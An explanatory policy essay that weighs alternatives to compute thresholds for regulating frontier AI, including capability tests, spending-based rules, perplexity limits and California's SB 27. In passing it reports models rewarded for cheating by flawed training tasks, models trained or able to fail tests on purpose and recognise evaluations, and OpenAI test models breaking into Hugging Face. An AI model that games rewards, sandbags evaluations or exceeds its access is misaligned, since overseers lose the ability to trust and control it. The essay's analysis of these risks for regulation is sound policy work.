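People who reject compute thresholds usually want regulators to measure something else, such as what a model can do, how well it predicts text, how people use it or how much its developer spends. Any replacement has to do the job compute does now, so the same five questions apply to each: whether it tracks danger, whether developers know the measurement early, whether outsiders can check it, whether developers can game it, and whom it exempts.

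Compute is a crude guide to danger, but developers know early how much a model will use. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says that compute is easy to verify and that using it as a measure spares small developers.

### Testing what models can do

A capability trigger would impose duties for any model that can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It tracks danger more closely than any other alternative.

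The simplest tests are lists of questions with known answers. Better ones imitate the threat itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry group, describes tests in which novices try to carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

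These tests are slow, and their results are often imprecise. Suppose 15 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to +27 points. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about 570 people in each group.

When a model succeeds at a test task, that proves it can help, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests can show the least a model is capable of but not the most, and that they can't reliably forecast what future models will do. Open Philanthropy adds that nobody yet understands how much a model's performance will change with later improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts or new tools.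 A reassuring result can therefore become outdated even if the model gets no further pretraining.

A legal limit also needs a scale, and single tests soon stop being useful. The GPQA science questions lasted about a year, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. The merged scale built by Ho and colleagues lasts longer because it links easy tests to hard ones. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay about the vertical axis of AI progress graphs, argues that no existing scale really measures capability. One popular scale uses the length of the tasks a model can complete. If capability rises in proportion to that length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than all previous progress in AI. On a merged index, progress looks steady and gradual. A legal limit set at "10% above today's best model" would therefore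 mean very different things on the two scales.

Timing is a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that dangerous behaviour may first appear during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to determine. They also note that if discovering a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one.

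Lawmakers can remove that incentive by making the tests compulsory, but then they have to decide who must run them. California's AB 1 would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which is much stricter testing than any American law now requires. It would also lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Its evaluators would examine models that a compute count had already selected.

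A cheap test could do some of that sorting instead. Asking the largest Llama 3 model 1,000 questions and letting it write 10,000 tokens about each would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. At the speed Meta achieved in training, that is just under six hours on one H100, which costs between $8 and $39 at October 2026 prices. The actual cost would be several times higher because chips are less efficient at writing text than at training, but a regulator could still afford to screen every notable open-weight model. Screening would catch efficient models and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. It wouldn't cover a model that the developer kept private or hadn't finished training, and a developer could train a model to fail the test on purpose.

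### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, an early critic of compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would rather classify companies than models. In their sample wording, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the last calendar year or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and would also consider counting only spending on compute.

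Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. The United States approves drugs one by one, because a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as companies, because a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, since some of the risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or a developer might quietly drop an internal safety check. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

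A company-based rule also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define when an adjusted model becomes a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its systems. This would cover even Anthropic's efficient models that fall below 10^26 FLOP.

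A company's spending on AI research is a fair guide to whether it might build the next leading model, though it is weak evidence of how dangerous a particular model is. Companies set budgets in advance, and auditors already check their accounts. A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under a $1 billion threshold, but other areas of law already treat firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. It could be harder to decide how much of an engineer's salary at a search company counts as AI research.

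This proposal would miss a small team with a new method. A team of twenty researchers, each paid $500,000, that rented 100 H100s for a year would cost between $11 million and $16 million, less than 2% of the trigger. The sample wording also covers only training on "extensive, diverse datasets", so it might not cover a method that learned from as little experience as a child does, even at a company that spent billions.

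Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their rules might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. This approach depends on the leading companies developing the dangerous abilities first and society having some time to prepare, but a small team with a new method might develop them first.

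### A limit on prediction error

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring a model's prediction error, which takes better algorithms into account. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, prediction error should indicate a model's abilities better than its training compute does. It can, for example, distinguish Chinchilla from Gopher, which were trained with about the same amount of compute.

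The score he uses, perplexity, comes directly from the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the right token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1.

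Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him asking developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

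A limit on pretraining loss would restrict the result of pretraining rather than the compute used. A developer can forecast the loss from smaller runs, watch it fall during training and stop at the limit. Weak models would also be exempt, however much compute they used. A company that repeated Meta's 2024 training run would get roughly the same loss as Meta did, so a limit set for the 2026 frontier would not affect it.

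A limit in this range might affect the leading companies almost immediately. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The trend may be less dramatic than it looks, because OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

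### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows his figures for four OpenAI models, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index.

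| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the company's progress.

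Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Suppose a developer alters a model with a loss of 0.70 so that it gives 6% of its probability to a meaningless token that never occurs and scales down its other probabilities proportionally. Its loss rises by −ln(0.94), or 0.06, which brings it back to 0.76. This hides nearly five months of progress at the recent rate, and the developer can then delete the token to recover the original model.

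An auditor would spot that trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect subtler ones. They also note that it may not be clear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

His third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed practice task can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. In that case, a limit on loss would come too late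 to stop AI from building its own successors. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. A regulator could make losses comparable by dividing by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same secret text. At present each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall.

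Loss figures can give the public information it would not otherwise have. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure, alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams.

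Together these measures track danger better than compute or loss does, but they are harder to check. If a model fails to evade monitoring in a test, that is weak evidence that it can't, especially if it recognises the test. The measured share of research done by AI depends on how one counts the work of an engineer who approves a hundred changes written by agents. Pachocki and Kaplan both describe commitments by the leading developers, so a team that made no commitment wouldn't have to report anything.

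### Capping research compute

California's SB 27 would turn some of these ideas into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and its sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the work further.

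Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, give the most detailed account. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. It covers a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From 1 April 2027, two limits would apply:

- **A cap on research.** The developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
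- **A waiting period.** For a set time after the last change to a new model's parameters, the developer could sell the model, test it, train it further or use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research.

According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets five companies, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. From July 2027, the office could also limit the pace of progress in other ways. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

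Unlike a ceiling on training, a cap of this kind would let a company train a model of any size if the run fitted within its share. It also limits the proportion of compute used for research rather than the amount. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research, and the cap is 40%. It can either cut research to 40 units or keep all 60 and add 50 units for serving customers, which raises the total to 150. A company with a popular product could therefore carry on almost as before, while one that only did research would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out.

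The bill addresses a specific danger and would take effect before anyone had been harmed. It is weaker on verification and on preventing gaming. Companies would report their compute every month, but independent verification of those reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose its own method of counting operations. Lifland and colleagues also worry that a large company could leave research to start-ups, which could use the company's newest models for that research without a waiting period.

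Lifland and colleagues are mainly concerned about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Both limits apply only to work with models above it, and the $1 billion counts only research on such models, so a company could do its research with smaller models instead. They think a newly trained model below the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger ones that a waiting period of several months would allow. Anthropic's efficient models make that easy to believe. SB 27 therefore has the main weakness of compute thresholds, although it was written to limit something else.

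### Data and uses

Lawmakers could regulate what goes into a model or what people do with it. Rules on data make sense for specialised models whose dangerous abilities come from particular data. President Biden's lower threshold for biology models was partly a data rule, although it still counted FLOP. General AI may have no distinctive training data to regulate. Current models learn from ordinary writing on almost every subject, and the method the critics expect might need very little data.

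Rules on how AI is used don't require counting anything, but they can burden a great many harmless people. A Texas bill considered in 2025, HB 1709, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect someone's access to jobs, loans or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

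The main weakness of such rules is that harm can occur before anyone uses the finished product. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so there was no customer whose use a law could have regulated.

### Who would notice a small team?

Suppose the critics are right, and a team of 20 people with a new method and 100 H100s trains general AI using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the computation a human brain does while growing up. No threshold for frontier models would apply, and most of the alternatives wouldn't cover the team either.

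| Measure | Compute as a first filter? | Would it notice the team? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests under AB 1 | Yes, 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Duties for anyone whose system shows a dangerous ability | No | Yes, once somebody tests the system and reports the result |
| Company spending above $1 billion | No, although much of the spending goes on compute | No |
| Limit on prediction error | No | Only if the system predicts text and the team has joined the agreement |
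| SB 27 | Yes, 10^25 FLOP, as well as spending | No |
| Rules on data | Sometimes | Only if the method needs regulated data |
| Rules on uses | No | Only when somebody puts the system to a regulated use |

The European Commission can classify models below 10^25 FLOP as systemic risks, a power close to the capability-based rule. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and the automatic duty to notify the Commission depends on compute. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a broader version that would place duties on any developer whose system "clearly exhibits" certain highly dangerous abilities. They would write such a rule cautiously, because experts still disagree about which abilities count and what evidence would show that a system has them.

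A rule of this kind could be used alongside a compute trigger. Someone experimenting at home would have no obligations until the system did something alarming, so the rule would need no inspections or register of chips. Developers would still have an incentive not to look for such behavior, though a law could weaken it by protecting those who promptly reported what they found. A team that wanted investors or customers would have to show somebody what its system could do, and evaluators could examine it then, but a team that wanted neither could stay hidden under every rule in the table.
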